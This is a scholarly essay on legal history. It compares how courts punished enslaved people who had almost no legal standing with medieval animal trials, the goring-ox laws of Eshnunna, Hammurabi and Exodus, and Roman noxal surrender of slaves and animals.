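# Criminal Liability of Enslaved People and Animal Trials: Duties Without Rights in Legal History

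## Duties without rights: the question and the terms

Courts have at times punished offenders who had almost no legal rights. Most of the evidence comes from two practices. Slaveholding societies, from ancient Rome to the American South, tried enslaved people as responsible offenders while treating them as property for most other purposes. In parts of Europe, from the thirteenth century onwards, lay courts tried pigs and other domestic animals for killing people, and church courts brought proceedings against insects and rats. Legal historians and theorists study both practices to ask whether a legal system can hold someone responsible for wrongdoing while denying them a say in the law.

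On 3 February 1791 five justices in Prince William County, Virginia, tried three enslaved men for breaking into a corn house and taking two bushels of corn worth ten pence. They sat as a court of oyer and terminer, in which local magistrates tried enslaved people for serious crimes without a jury. All three pleaded not guilty. After hearing witnesses, the justices acquitted the man the clerk called "big Peter" and sentenced the other two, James and Benjamin Coot, to hang on 12 March. They certified that each condemned man was worth £85, according to the court record in Historic Prince William's *Dumfries, Va., 3 February 1791*.

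If a white man had robbed James, James could not have testified against him. *The Law Only As an Enemy* (Higginbotham and Jacobs, 1992) explains that a Virginia statute of 1785 allowed Black witnesses to testify only in cases against Black defendants and in civil suits to which a Black person was a party. James also could not have sued the robber, because the only suit he could bring was one for his own freedom.

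Four centuries earlier, a hangman in the Norman town of Falaise acknowledged payment for dragging and hanging a sow about three years old. The sow had eaten the face of a baby in its crib, and the baby had died. The receipt, dated 9 January 1386 and translated in Executed Today's *1386* (2013), lists ten sous and ten deniers for the work and ten sous more for a new glove.

### The terms

Responsibility here means that the law treats a person or animal as the wrongdoer and may make them suffer for the wrong. The word describes legal treatment and leaves open whether anybody deserved it. If the court at Falaise hanged the sow for what the sow had done, the sow was responsible by this definition, even if holding a sow responsible makes little sense.

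Standing is the ability to act and be heard in law in one's own name: to sue, testify, appeal and claim protection. Practising lawyers usually use the word more narrowly, to mean a party's entitlement to bring a particular suit. The broad sense suits this history better because slave law withheld nearly all of these abilities at once.

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights, duties or both. Human beings are the obvious example, and corporations are the most common non-human one. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) also lists temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

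"Person" is the least reliable of these words. One passage in the *Digest*, the sixth-century collection of Roman juristic writing, says that slaves are not persons in civil law but that all men are equal under natural law (printed in English in the University of Wisconsin's *Due Process, Equality, and Slavery in Later Roman Law*). Yet Roman jurists also called slaves *personae*, as Pelloso (2018) points out in *Serviles personae in Roman Law*. The word suggested an actor's mask, and so a role in law. Pelloso adds that a free Roman son could own nothing and sue no one while in his father's power, even if he was consul, and argues that historians distort Roman law when they read modern ideas of "capacity" into it. This warning about vocabulary seems right, but the comparison is less convincing as evidence that the son's position resembled the slave's, since the son could expect independence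 in time, while the slave, as Pelloso grants, could only wish for freedom.

American statutes were blunter but no more consistent. South Carolina declared slaves to be "chattels personal" (movable property) for all "purposes whatsoever", in the text Harriet Beecher Stowe quoted in *What Is Slavery?*, yet its courts tried them for crimes. The abolitionist William Goodell wrote in 1853 that a slave, though a chattel on every other occasion, "becomes 'a person' whenever he is to be punished". Goodell overstated a little, because freedom suits existed, but his description holds for everyday life.

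Some judges have treated rights and duties as inseparable. When campaigners asked New York courts to free captive chimpanzees, the courts refused to treat the animals as persons because, they reasoned, rights presuppose duties within a social contract. Chesterman reports that critics answered that infants and comatose patients have no such duties and are still persons. These examples show that rights can exist without duties, while enslaved people are the main historical example of duties without rights.

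Writers on artificial intelligence now cite both histories. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) traces discussion of slavery and dangerous animals as precedents for machines back to 1981. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe (2025) wants the law to treat AI systems as "legal actors" with duties and not necessarily any rights. O'Keefe acknowledges enslaved people as the "troublesome historical exception" and rejects the slave codes as a model.

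### Punishment, owner liability and removal of a danger

If the authorities at Falaise had made the sow's owner pay the child's family, they would have dealt with the harm without punishing the sow. The same would be true if they had killed the sow without ceremony, as a farmer kills a dog that attacks sheep, to stop it from hurting another child.

Under owner liability, a court can order an owner to pay without deciding whether the person or animal that did the damage was guilty. It needs to know only who owned or kept the offender, and sometimes whether the owner was careless. Removal of a danger is meant to prevent future harm, so the authorities can act before anyone is hurt, and a strong fence may work as well as killing. Punishment is imposed on the wrongdoer because of a past wrong, so it fails completely if the court punishes the wrong person or animal.

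A single act can serve more than one of these ends, and officials did not always distinguish between them. In 1859 Chief Justice Roger Taney, sitting as a circuit judge in Virginia, heard the case of Amy, an enslaved defendant charged under a federal statute against stealing letters from the mail. The statute provided for fines as well as imprisonment. Taney recognized that a fine would be meaningless for a defendant who could own no property. Jailing Amy until her master paid it would be no better, he wrote, since that meant "punishing an innocent man for the crime of another". He separated punishment from owner liability here with some care. But he justified punishing enslaved people by society's right to act "for its own safety", which would equally justify a protective measure such as quarantine.

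Virginia reimbursed owners whose slaves its courts condemned to death, as with the £85 certificates in Prince William County. The public therefore paid the owner for the loss of the offender, whereas under owner liability the owner would have paid for the harm the offender did.

### Four questions for every regime

Because labels such as "person" and "property" settle so little, it is more useful to put the same questions to each body of law:

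1. Does the rule address the wrongdoer itself?
2. Does it require understanding or fault?
3. Can the wrongdoer get a hearing?
4. Does the law protect the wrongdoer against others?

A rule that owners must pen their pigs applies to the owners, while a rule under which a pig is hanged at least purports to apply to the pig. Whether a law applied to enslaved people themselves could depend on the duty it imposed. In 1781 the Prince William County court convicted an enslaved man named Billy of treason, for trying to escape to the British and for giving them aid and comfort, and sentenced him to hang. The Library of Virginia's *Can an enslaved person commit treason?* recounts that three justices of the peace then asked Governor Thomas Jefferson for a reprieve, arguing that slaves were not citizens and therefore could not commit treason. Their objection concerned only allegiance, which they thought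 a state could not demand of a man it refused to count as a citizen, and did not extend to the law of theft and murder.

Modern criminal law usually has an intent requirement, or *mens rea*, under which a crime needs a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. The idea is old. Under another passage of the *Digest*, judges in the more serious crimes must ask whether the offender acted intentionally or by accident. Intent is irrelevant under a rule that any animal that kills a person must die. Rules that consider the owner's fault but not the animal's are usually rules of owner liability. In the 1791 trial, the justices at least treated guilt as individual, since they released Peter and condemned the two men tried with him, though the clerk recorded no reasons.

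A hearing can be more or less complete. James and Coot entered pleas and heard witnesses swear oaths against them in open court, but they had no jury, and slaves in Virginia could not appeal. In *Anderson v. Commonwealth* (1835), the General Court of Virginia confirmed its 1823 ruling that no writ of error, the ordinary means of bringing a judgment before a higher court, was available after a slave's trial. A person could also supply evidence without getting a hearing. Roman judges could have slaves tortured for evidence even in disputes about money, which used the slaves' knowledge but gave them no say in the case. Virginia's act of 1723, in the text printed by Encyclopedia Virginia, listed the offender's own confession first among the kinds of evidence a court could rely on. Animals cannot plead, testify or confess, so for them the question is whether anyone spoke on their behalf and whether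 it made a difference.

Protection is the easiest of the four to misread. A law against killing another man's slave may protect the slave's life or the owner's investment, and the wording often does not show which. June Guild, who compiled Virginia's race laws in 1936, observed that a slave could be the subject of a homicide, as the victim, and also of a larceny, as the stolen goods. Enforcement matters as much as wording. Higginbotham and Jacobs cite the historian Kenneth Stampp's finding that white people who killed slaves usually went unpunished.

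### Where the two cases part

Enslaved people, unlike animals, understood the law, so the apparent likeness between the answers for the two is misleading. They knew what the law forbade and how it would punish them, and some knew it well enough to sue for their freedom. They could answer for their acts as well as any other adult. They were wronged by being enslaved, and then by a criminal law that demanded their obedience, punished them more severely than white people for the same offences, and gave them almost nothing in return. Understanding such a law does not settle whether anyone owes it obedience.

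The sow understood none of this. Lack of standing was a grave injury to James, but it did not injure the sow, because a pig loses nothing when it is refused the right to testify. We need to explain instead why a public officer at Falaise hanged an animal for an act it could not have known was wrong.

Only the legal rules should be compared, not the enslaved people and the animals. Slaveholders themselves compared enslaved people with animals. Pelloso notes that the Roman writer Varro classed the slave as a speaking tool, property in the same way as oxen and wagons.

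### What the evidence can show

Codes and statutes are poor evidence of how often their rules were applied, and even poorer evidence of what happened outside the courts. Higginbotham and Jacobs, who studied thousands of statutes and cases from Virginia and other states, warn that most of the cruelty took place on plantations, where masters beat and sometimes killed enslaved people in private. They still think the statutes are worth studying, and quote the historian Winthrop Jordan's view that statutes usually describe behaviour inaccurately but are probably the best single guide to how a society thought people should behave.

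Trial records and financial accounts come closer to practice, but they are fragmentary. The Prince William County record, which survives among the papers of Virginia's governor, establishes that James and Coot were sentenced to die on 12 March. It does not establish whether they were executed that day. The Falaise receipt shows that an official paid a man to hang a sow, but it does not record what the judge believed. Later writers claimed that the executioner first mutilated the sow's snout and one foreleg, apparently to match the child's wounds. Historians dispute such details, according to Discover Wildlife, although there is little doubt about the hanging.

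The reasons have to be found in juristic writing and court opinions, which record only what a jurist or judge was willing to put on paper. These sources also cover an unrepresentative sample of cases. An enslaved defendant in Virginia had no appeal, so a routine conviction for stealing corn was unlikely to reach a judge who would write an opinion about it. The reasoning that survives comes mostly from cases that somebody at the time found difficult, like Amy's.

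## Ancient law codes: the ox that gores

Some of the earliest written rules about animals that kill people come from Mesopotamia, and they are mostly about money. In 1945 and 1947 archaeologists at Tell Harmal, on the edge of Baghdad, dug up two clay tablets containing the laws of Eshnunna, a kingdom east of the Tigris that Hammurabi of Babylon later conquered. These laws are older than Hammurabi's, which date from the eighteenth century BC, though Yaron (1988), in *The Laws of Eshnunna*, warns that nobody can say by how much. Chapter 21 of the Book of Exodus contains a third set of rules.

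All three collections have rules about an ox that gores. One rule is so nearly identical in Eshnunna and Exodus that Yaron thinks both took it from legal practice common to the region. But only Exodus requires that the ox be killed.

### The rules side by side

The shared rule, found in Eshnunna 53 and Exodus 21:35, is that when one ox kills another, the two owners divide the price of the live ox and also divide the carcass. If the animals were worth the same, each owner bears half the loss. The rule applies whichever ox attacked, although a Roman jurist whom Yaron quotes thought that this should matter. Yaron suggests that the rule may have appealed to courts because people often could not find out what had happened. Exodus 21:36 adds that an owner who knew his ox was a gorer and failed to guard it must replace the dead ox and may keep the carcass.

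When the victim is a person, the owner's liability depends largely on whether he had been warned. In Eshnunna, the authorities of the ward, or city district, gave a formal warning. Exodus also mentions a warning but does not identify who gave it. The table gives the sums in shekels of silver, with sixty shekels to the mina.

| | Eshnunna 53–55 | Hammurabi 250–252 | Exodus 21:28–36 |
|---|---|---|---|
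| No warning, person killed | No rule | No claim against the owner | Owner not liable, but loses the ox |
| Warning ignored, free victim | 40 shekels | 30 shekels | Owner's death, or a ransom |
| Enslaved victim | 15 shekels, after a warning | 20 shekels, after a warning | 30 shekels to the slaveholder; the verse mentions no warning |
| The ox, if it kills a person | No rule | No rule | Death by stoning; nobody may eat the flesh |

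The laws of Eshnunna do not mention an ox's first attack on a person, but this omission probably means little. Yaron describes the laws as a loose compilation and assumes that the owner was not liable in such a case, as under Hammurabi 250.

### One ox, two deaths

Suppose the owner of an ox known to gore ignores a warning, and the ox kills a free man and then an enslaved man.

Under the laws of Eshnunna, the owner of an ox that gores someone to death pays 40 shekels if the victim is a free man and 15 if the victim is enslaved. Under Hammurabi's laws he pays 30 and 20 shekels respectively, if he neither dealt with the ox's horns nor tied it up. The ratio between the two payments therefore falls from 8:3 to 3:2. Under both sets of laws, the owner may keep the ox.

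Exodus requires the community to stone an ox that kills a free man, so the same ox could go on to kill an enslaved man only if it reached him before anyone stopped it. The owner would then forfeit his life for the free man's death unless he paid a ransom, for which Exodus fixes no amount. For the enslaved man's death, he would pay the slaveholder thirty shekels, and the enslaved man's family would get nothing under this rule.

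Under Exodus, the ox must die whether it killed a free or an enslaved person. Exodus therefore treats the enslaved victim as a human being in its rule about the ox, but as the slaveholder's loss in its rule about payment. The Mesopotamian rules treat the death only as a loss to the slaveholder.

The Mesopotamian sums also seem to depend on the victim, not the ox. Eshnunna's forty shekels is also the sum for killing a free man in a brawl, and Hammurabi's thirty likewise matches his sum for a death in a brawl. In Eshnunna, the owner of a vicious dog pays the same as the owner of a goring ox. Under the next rule, if a sagging wall collapses after a warning and kills someone, the owner may lose his life, though nobody supposes that the wall was guilty. All these rules hold the owner liable or, in the case of the wall, punish him, and none penalizes the animal.

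The legal historian Martin David argued that Eshnunna's law was easier on the owner of an ox than on the owner of a wall because an ox has some will of its own and acts independently of its owner. Yaron objects that neither Mesopotamian code recognizes an animal's will anywhere else. He suspects that a king issued the harsher rule on walls after one particularly outrageous collapse.

### What is peculiar to Exodus

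In the translation on Biblia's *Exodus 21:28–36*, an ox that kills for the first time "shall be stoned", "its flesh shall not be eaten", and its owner "shall not be liable". The owner still loses a valuable animal and its meat.

Albrecht Goetze, who first published the Eshnunna tablets, tried to narrow the gap between the codes by suggesting that the sale in Eshnunna 53 was for slaughter. Yaron convincingly replied that if owners had to slaughter every ox after its first attack, there would have been no known gorers for the next rule to cover.

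The penalty for a warned owner is equally unusual. Elsewhere biblical law forbids a killer's family to buy off a death sentence, but Exodus 21:30 allows this owner to redeem his life. Heger (2005), in *Source of Law in the Biblical and Mesopotamian Law Collections*, explains that the owner was negligent but did not intend to defy God, so the matter was mainly between human beings. Jackson (1974), in *The Goring Ox Again*, adds that the victim's relatives could refuse a ransom. If they accepted one, the owner had to pay whatever they asked.

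Jackson also proposes changing one letter of the Hebrew verb, so that the owner fails to destroy the ox, as in the ancient Greek translation, rather than to "guard" it. The penalty would then mirror the offence, since an owner who failed to kill his ox is himself liable to be killed. On either reading, he is punished for his own omission and not as a substitute for the ox.

Exodus 21:31 applies the same rule when the victim is a son or daughter. Hammurabi's laws sometimes punished an offender by punishing his child. If a house collapsed and killed the owner's son, the builder's son was put to death. According to *How Exodus Revises the Laws of Hammurabi*, an essay on TheTorah.com, verse 31 explicitly rejects that practice. Jackson doubts this because no known law punished an ox owner's child for a goring. He thinks a later editor added the verse to complete the list of victims.

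### Why stone an ox?

Many older scholars took the stoning of the ox to be an execution for murder. They thought Exodus preserved an archaic idea, already abandoned in the Mesopotamian laws, that an animal could be a criminal. Others agreed that the ox was punished for taking a human life but did not consider this a relic of primitive thought. They cited Genesis 9:5, where God demands human lifeblood back "from the hand of every living thing", and concluded that Israel valued human life too highly to let even an animal take it unpunished.

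A second group of explanations starts from the ban on eating the meat. Moshe Greenberg wrote that "the beast is laden with guilt and is therefore an object of horror". Others called the carcass taboo or unclean, and some thought that anyone who ate it would take on the blood-guilt.

The Assyriologist J. J. Finkelstein, whose book *The Ox That Gored* appeared in 1981, offered a different explanation. Biblical law reserved stoning for crimes that threatened the whole community, such as worshipping foreign gods. In a 1973 article, which Jackson quotes, Finkelstein called a fatal goring "a variety of 'high treason' against the divinely ordained hierarchy of creation". God had set humans above animals, and the ox had overturned that order. This explains why the ox must die even when its owner is blameless, and why the victim's status is irrelevant. It also means the ox need not have understood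 anything. Yaron agrees with Finkelstein that the biblical author adopted and transformed older rules, and insists that nobody should read the stoning back into the Mesopotamian codes.

Jackson rejects both the murder reading and the treason reading. In biblical law a murdered man's kinsman pursued the killer and killed him on the spot, usually by the sword. Stoning was unsuitable for this because it needed a crowd and a public place, and no biblical law on human homicide prescribes it. When the Bible describes stoning as a judicial sentence, the offence is always intentional. This counts against Finkelstein's treason reading, since an ox cannot intend treason. A defender could reply that the ox upsets the order of creation whatever it intended, but it would still differ from the idolater, who is stoned for an intentional offence.

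Jackson proposes that the stoning began as self-protection. In several biblical stories, a frightened crowd threatens to stone someone without trial, as when thirsty Israelites threaten Moses, or David's men threaten him after a raid on their families. The closest parallel is at Mount Sinai, where the people must stone or shoot any person or animal that touches the mountain, so that nobody has to touch the offender. Early herders may have thrown stones only to drive a dangerous ox into the desert. Jackson thinks the meat of a stoned ox was unfit to eat for much the same reason that Exodus 22:30 forbids the flesh of animals torn in the field.

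Jackson argues more convincingly against the murder reading than for the alternative. The difference between stoning and the kinsman's revenge appears in the texts, but the herders are a conjecture, and he has to explain why a rule suited to semi-nomadic life survived in a settled society, where he admits it should have lapsed. He suggests that people later gave it a penal or religious meaning. *The Law of the Goring Ox*, another essay on TheTorah.com, also plays down punishment, but presents the stoning as a way for the community to vent its rage.

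One other biblical law does look like punishment of an animal. Leviticus 20:15–16 requires the death of an animal with which a person has had sex. The animal did not initiate the act and is not dangerous, so the law cannot be meant to protect people. Jackson thinks the idea of punishing animals grew out of the ox law, which began as a safety measure, and then shaped this one.

### The court of twenty-three

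The rabbis of the first centuries AD required a full trial before a goring ox could be stoned. Under the Mishnah, the collection of Jewish law compiled around AD 200, a court of twenty-three judges tries the ox, as it would a person on a capital charge.

The rabbis based the ox's trial on Exodus 21:29, which says that the ox is stoned and "its owner also shall be put to death". Torah In Motion's *Sanhedrin 15* explains that they refused to execute a man for what his animal had done. They instead read the words about the owner as a rule of procedure, under which a court needs twenty-three judges to condemn the ox, the same number it would need to condemn the owner. They left the negligent owner to the judgment of heaven.

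According to Feintuch's *Who's afraid of the big fat ox?*, the proceeding against the ox required two competent witnesses and a majority of the judges, and the ox had to be present. Jackson notes that the ox did not get every safeguard a human defendant had.

The rabbis also required intent, which the biblical text never mentions. If an ox accidentally killed a man while rubbing against a wall to scratch itself, the court acquitted it. The court also acquitted an ox that meant to kill one kind of victim but killed another, by analogy with the law of murder. The ox received something like a hearing, though it could not contribute to it.

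Later Jewish thinkers were uncomfortable with punishing the ox. The twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides held that the loss of the ox was meant to make owners more careful. But Jewish law, as Maimonides himself set it out, had courts try an ox even if it had no owner at the time, when the penalty could not serve that purpose. Nahmanides, a century later, denied that an animal had any mental capacity that could justify punishment, and could only call the law a divine decree beyond human understanding.

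Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Mishpatim* reports one Talmudic explanation that also gives the ban on the meat a practical purpose, which was to stop an owner from rushing to slaughter the ox before the sentence so as to save the value of its meat.

### Athens and Plato

The Athenians tried objects as well as animals. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a fourth-century BC work from Aristotle's school, lists the trial of animals and lifeless things among the duties of the king archon, the city's chief religious magistrate. Demosthenes explains in his speech *Against Aristocrates* that if a stone or a piece of wood or iron struck and killed someone, and the relatives had the object but did not know who had thrown it, they could bring a case against the object at the Prytaneion, a public building. The orator Aeschines adds that the Athenians cast such things beyond their borders.

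Plato sets out a similar procedure in Book 9 of the *Laws*, his dialogue about founding an imaginary city. When an animal kills a person, the relatives prosecute it for murder before officials who patrol the countryside. If they convict it, they kill it and throw the body over the border. Plato exempts animals that kill while competing in public games. When a lifeless object kills someone, the nearest relative appoints a neighbour as judge, purifies himself and his family, and has the object thrown out of the country. A thunderbolt is exempt because it comes from a god. If an animal only damages a neighbour's property, Plato makes the owner pay.

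Purification explains much of the Greek rules. Relatives who cleanse themselves and expel a stone are dealing with pollution, and a stone has no mind to blame. This explanation fits Exodus less well, because its law of the ox mentions no cleansing. But Plato also writes of prosecution for murder, and he may not have separated pollution from blame.

Finkelstein would have resisted calling any of this the punishment of animals or objects. According to Medieval Karl's *The Ox That Gored, Jacob J. Finkelstein*, a blogger's summary of the book, he traced the European trials to a distinctively Christian culture and denied that the ancient Greeks had any laws holding nonhumans legally responsible. The Athenian texts make that denial hard to accept unless the hearings at the Prytaneion were only rituals and did not judge the object.

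### From rule to practice

No surviving record from ancient Israel shows a community stoning an ox. Jackson concedes that nobody knows whether the rule was in use throughout biblical times. In a later book, *Wisdom-Laws* (2006), Jackson argues that many of these Exodus laws were "self-executing", meaning that people could apply them without going to court. If so, the lack of court records doesn't show whether people followed the law.

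The rabbinic evidence is only slightly better. One tradition holds that a cock was stoned in Jerusalem in the mid-first century AD for killing a person, but later rabbis preserved the story, and no record of the proceedings supports it. Trials of oxen had long ceased by the time medieval commentators were debating the court of twenty-three.

Demosthenes probably did not invent the court at the Prytaneion, since he was addressing Athenian jurors who knew their city's courts. However, he does not describe an actual trial there. Plato wrote his procedure for an imaginary city.

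Yaron cites a real Mesopotamian lawsuit, from the town of Nuzi, in a footnote. One ox had killed another, and the outcome depended on whether the surviving ox had gored the dead one.

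## Roman legal writing: surrendering the offending slave or animal

A Roman whose horse injured someone could either pay for the damage or give the horse to the victim. He had the same choice if his slave stole from someone. Roman jurists nevertheless held that the slave had done wrong and that the horse was incapable of doing wrong.

Historians call the remedy noxal surrender, after *noxa*, a word Roman writers used for a wrong, its penalty and the slave who had committed it. It belonged to the law of delict, under which someone who committed a private wrong, such as theft or damage, owed the victim a money penalty. The Twelve Tables, Rome's first written code (about 450 BC), provided for surrender in cases of theft. The *lex Aquilia*, a statute (probably third century BC), did so for damage to property. The praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice, later added robbery and outrage,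 which meant assault or insult. Gaius, a jurist of the second century AD, described the system for students. In 533 the emperor Justinian kept most of it in the *Digest* and in an official textbook, which Moyle (1913) translated in *The Institutes of Justinian*.

### Pay or surrender

A slave could not be the defendant in a private suit, so the victim of a theft sued the slave's owner. Book 9 of the *Digest*, in the English version by Scott (1932), *The Digest or Pandects*, describes the procedure. The praetor first needed to know whether the owner had the slave "in his power", meaning that he could produce him. The owner of a runaway could not, so the victim had to wait until the owner recovered the slave. If an owner denied having the slave, the victim could either make him swear to it or sue him for the full sum, without the option of surrendering the slave instead, and win by proving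 the denial false.

An owner who admitted having the slave could choose whether to defend him, but if he refused, he had to hand the slave over as though he had lost the case. The texts require no finding that the slave had stolen anything. Other people with money at stake, such as a creditor who held the slave as security, could take over the defence so that the owner's negligence would not harm them. The slave had no right to defend himself, but a free son in his father's power did, since the jurist Pomponius wrote that a free person must always have the chance to do so.

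If the owner fought the case and lost, the judge ordered him to pay, but he could still avoid paying by surrendering the slave. He had to give up the whole slave, so a joint owner could not hand over only his half. When the slave had wronged several people, the first of them to win a judgment took him.

Surrender made the victim the slave's permanent owner and released the former owner from liability, even if the slave was worth less than the penalty. Brtko (2025), in *Noxae deditio delikventného otroka v prameňoch rímskeho práva*, explains that owners originally used mancipation, a formal ceremony for conveying slaves and certain other property. From the end of the Republic they could also simply hand over the slave, and the praetor then protected the victim's title. The victim could put the slave to work or take revenge on him.

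Justinian's textbook let a surrendered slave apply to the praetor and obtain his freedom, even against his new master's will, if he could find enough money to compensate that master in full. This gave him some limited legal standing, but it was probably of little practical use. Slaves owned nothing in law, although some managed a fund called the *peculium* with their masters' permission, and it is hard to see where a slave who had just been surrendered would find the money.

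### Liability that follows the wrongdoer

These suits followed the principle the jurists called *noxa caput sequitur*, meaning that liability follows the wrongdoer. The victim sued whoever owned the slave at the time of the suit, even if that person had bought him after the theft. If the owner had freed the slave, the victim sued the freed person directly. Conversely, if a free man committed a delict and later became a slave, his new master faced the noxal action in his place, as Moyle's translation shows.

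An owner who had known of the wrong and could have prevented it owed the full penalty and could not surrender the slave instead. The table, based on the excerpts in Scott, shows the other effects of his knowledge.

| Event before the trial | Owner did not know | Owner knew and could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner sells the slave | The buyer is liable and may surrender him | The seller remains liable, unless the victim sues the buyer |
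| Owner frees the slave | The freed person is liable | The former owner remains liable, and so is the freed person |
| Slave dies | Nobody is liable | The owner remains liable |
| Owner dies | The heir who takes over the slave is liable | The owner's personal liability ends |

If the owner had not known of the offence, liability therefore passed with the slave to any new owner and ended when the slave died, while an owner who had known was liable for his own wrong. The rule about freed people is the clearest sign that the jurists regarded the slave as responsible. Once there was no owner to sue, they allowed the claim against the person who had committed the act rather than letting it lapse.

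Roman law did not let a master and his slave sue each other over a wrong one had done the other. If a slave stole from his master and the master later sold or freed him, the master could not sue either the buyer or the freed man. If another man's slave stole from you and you then bought him, you lost your claim permanently, even if you sold him again. A slave whose master had wronged him could not sue even after gaining his freedom. The rule bound both, but a master could punish his slave without suing, whereas the slave had no other remedy. The jurists still classed a slave's taking of his master's property as theft, and anyone who had helped him was liable for it.

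### A theft of silver plate

Suppose a slave worth 50 gold pieces steals silver plate worth 20, and the victim gets the plate back. The victim can still claim the penalty, because Moyle's text treats the recovery of stolen goods as a separate matter. The penalty for ordinary theft was double the value of the goods, or 40 gold pieces here. The owner would pay this rather than surrender a slave worth 50.

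If someone caught the slave in the act, the penalty was fourfold. The owner would then owe 80 gold pieces, so he would do better to hand over the slave and lose only 50. But if he had known about the theft and could have stopped it, he would have to pay the 80.

An owner who thought only of money would surrender the slave for an ordinary theft if the stolen silver was worth more than half the slave's price, or more than a quarter if the slave was caught in the act. The penalty was the same for a free thief as for a slave, but what happened to the slave depended on his price relative to the silver's. An owner might therefore keep a skilled craftsman but surrender a farm labourer for the same theft.

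### Acting on orders

Roman jurists disagreed about whether a slave who stole or killed on his master's orders was responsible. In this debate they came closer than anywhere else in Roman private law to asking what legal duties a person without rights has.

The first question was whether the owner had "knowledge", which the jurist Paul defined as knowing of the act and being able to prevent it (Scott). An owner who watched from the far bank of a river while his slave did damage on the other side did not "know" in this sense. Ulpian wrote that if an owner knew his slave was going to kill someone, the law regarded the owner himself as the killer.

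Celsus, a jurist of the early second century AD, concluded that a slave who obeyed an order had done no wrong. Under the Twelve Tables, he thought, slaves were expected to disobey such orders, but the *lex Aquilia* excused a slave who obeyed, because he would have died if he had refused. Ulpian accepted that an order might excuse a slave, but he questioned how a slave could be excused when his owner had only failed to stop him. He sided with the jurist Julian, who allowed the victim to sue over the slave's wrong as well as the owner's. Paul agreed that it would be unjust to leave the slave's malice unpunished, though he let the victim collect only one penalty.

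D'Orazio (2025), in *Obligatio e responsabilità nelle azioni nossali. Dalle XII Tavole alla lex Aquilia*, takes Celsus's explanation seriously as history. In the fifth century BC, slaves were few and lived almost as members of the family, so it made some sense to hold them responsible for their own decisions. By the time of the *lex Aquilia*, conquest was bringing in large numbers of slaves and owners had come to regard them as mere property, which made it less realistic to treat every slave as an independent agent.

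This is plausible, but later jurists did not simply follow the trend. Alfenus, writing more than a century before Celsus, held that a slave who killed, stole or turned pirate on his master's orders could not always escape punishment, and that a court should try him for piracy once he was free. He was more lenient about a scuffle that grew out of a legal dispute. Labeo also allowed a suit against a freed man for an outrage he had committed on orders, reasoning that a slave need not obey in everything. D'Orazio infers from the wording that such slaves usually went unpunished and that the jurists were trying to narrow the excuse. A slave who obeyed a criminal order might still be sued by the victim years later, even though his master could have killed him for refusing.

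### Damage by animals

The action for damage by animals also came from the Twelve Tables and closely resembles the noxal action for slaves. The victim sued the animal's current owner, even if the animal had been sold since the damage, and that owner could either pay or surrender the animal. The claim lapsed if the animal died before the parties had formally joined issue. An owner who falsely denied in court that the animal was his lost the right to surrender it.

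The jurists explained the surrender of animals and slaves differently. Ulpian called damage by an animal *pauperies*, which he defined as damage done without wrong, because an animal lacks reason and so cannot commit a wrong. In another passage in Scott, he compared damage done by an insane person with damage done by an animal or by a tile falling from a roof. He exempted small children for the same reason, but held an older boy liable if he was capable of doing wrong. The jurists therefore treated understanding as necessary for wrongdoing, and they held that slaves, like free adults, had it.

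Roman jurists could not treat an animal as being at fault, so they asked whether it had acted contrary to its nature. If a horse kicked a man who was patting it, its owner was liable. If it kicked because someone had hurt it, the victim had to sue that person. If a mule threw its load because the driver had overloaded it, the driver was to blame. The action for harm done by animals did not cover a bear, because bears are savage by nature. A bear that escaped also no longer had an owner.

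One Roman rule comes close to judging the animals, though it only decided which owner bore the loss. When one ram or bull killed another, the jurist Quintus Mucius allowed a claim only if the survivor had started the fight. The survivor's owner then had to pay or surrender the animal. The laws of Eshnunna, by contrast, split the loss whichever ox had attacked.

The owner of an animal paid the amount of the damage, whereas the owner of a thieving slave paid two or four times the value of the stolen goods, which also had to be returned. The extra payment was a penalty for wrongdoing, and the jurists did not think an animal could do wrong. Unlike an animal, a slave could also be sued in person after his owner freed him.

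When someone killed a slave, however, Roman law grouped slaves with livestock. Under the first chapter of the *lex Aquilia*, anyone who unlawfully killed another man's slave or herd animal owed the owner the slave's or animal's highest value in the past year. Gaius remarked that the statute placed slaves in the same category as sheep, goats, oxen, horses, mules and asses. But in Moyle's text, the owner of a murdered slave could bring a capital charge against the killer instead of suing for damages. This made killing a slave a crime, though the passage lets the owner decide whether to prosecute.

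### What surrender was for

Gaius justified the system by arguing that it would be unjust for fathers or masters to lose more than the wrongdoers' own bodies through the misconduct of their sons or slaves. Justinian's textbook repeats this reason. On this view, surrender limited the owner's loss. The praetor also limited it when several slaves of one household stole together, by letting the victim collect only what he would have got if a single free man had committed the theft.

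Twentieth-century historians looked for an older purpose. D'Orazio recounts a mid-century debate between Fernand De Visscher and Giovanni Pugliese. De Visscher traced the practice of surrendering a culprit to clan feuds in a time before courts, when a whole clan answered for the wrong of one member. Later the clan could avoid war by breaking its ties with the culprit and handing him over to the injured clan. De Visscher saw this as a step from collective vengeance towards individual responsibility. He argued that the owner had no legal duty to surrender the culprit until the victim formally demanded it before a magistrate. Pugliese disagreed and argued that the owner had a true obligation.

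D'Orazio accepts that vengeance came first but doubts that surrender was meant to make it possible. He suggests that surrender may have been meant to confine vengeance to the culprit's body and protect the rest of the family. He also argues that the owner's duty was later reversed. Under the Twelve Tables the owner had to surrender the slave but could buy him back, whereas by Gaius's time he had to pay but could surrender the slave instead. D'Orazio connects this change with the price of slaves, who were scarce and valuable early on but later often worth less than the penalty.

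Carlo Pelloso reads Gaius more narrowly. He thinks Gaius meant only owners who did not know of the wrong, a distinction introduced with the *lex Aquilia*. If so, the passage is not evidence for earlier times. D'Orazio replies that Gaius plainly meant to explain why the system was introduced, and that Gaius knew the Twelve Tables well enough to write a six-book commentary on them. D'Orazio concedes that Gaius may have read later ideas back into the early law.

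According to Brtko, surrender served several purposes. It gave the owner an alternative to paying, and it gave the victim the slave's labour, a chance of revenge and, most importantly, legal and physical control. This describes the effects of surrender well, but it does not settle why the Romans introduced it.

Each proposed purpose leaves some rule unexplained. Limiting the owner's loss cannot explain why the victim could sue a freed slave, who no longer had an owner to protect. Individual responsibility cannot explain the surrender of a horse, or why a gang of slaves together owed no more than one free thief. Vengeance fits badly with the Twelve Tables' treatment of thieves caught in the act, because the slave was punished directly and his owner did not need to surrender him. According to a passage D'Orazio quotes from the Roman writer Aulus Gellius, a free thief was to be flogged and handed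 over to the victim, while a slave was to be flogged and thrown from a rock. D'Orazio cites this treatment as proof that early law held slaves fully responsible, and says that it made no distinction between slave and free, although the punishments in the passage differ.

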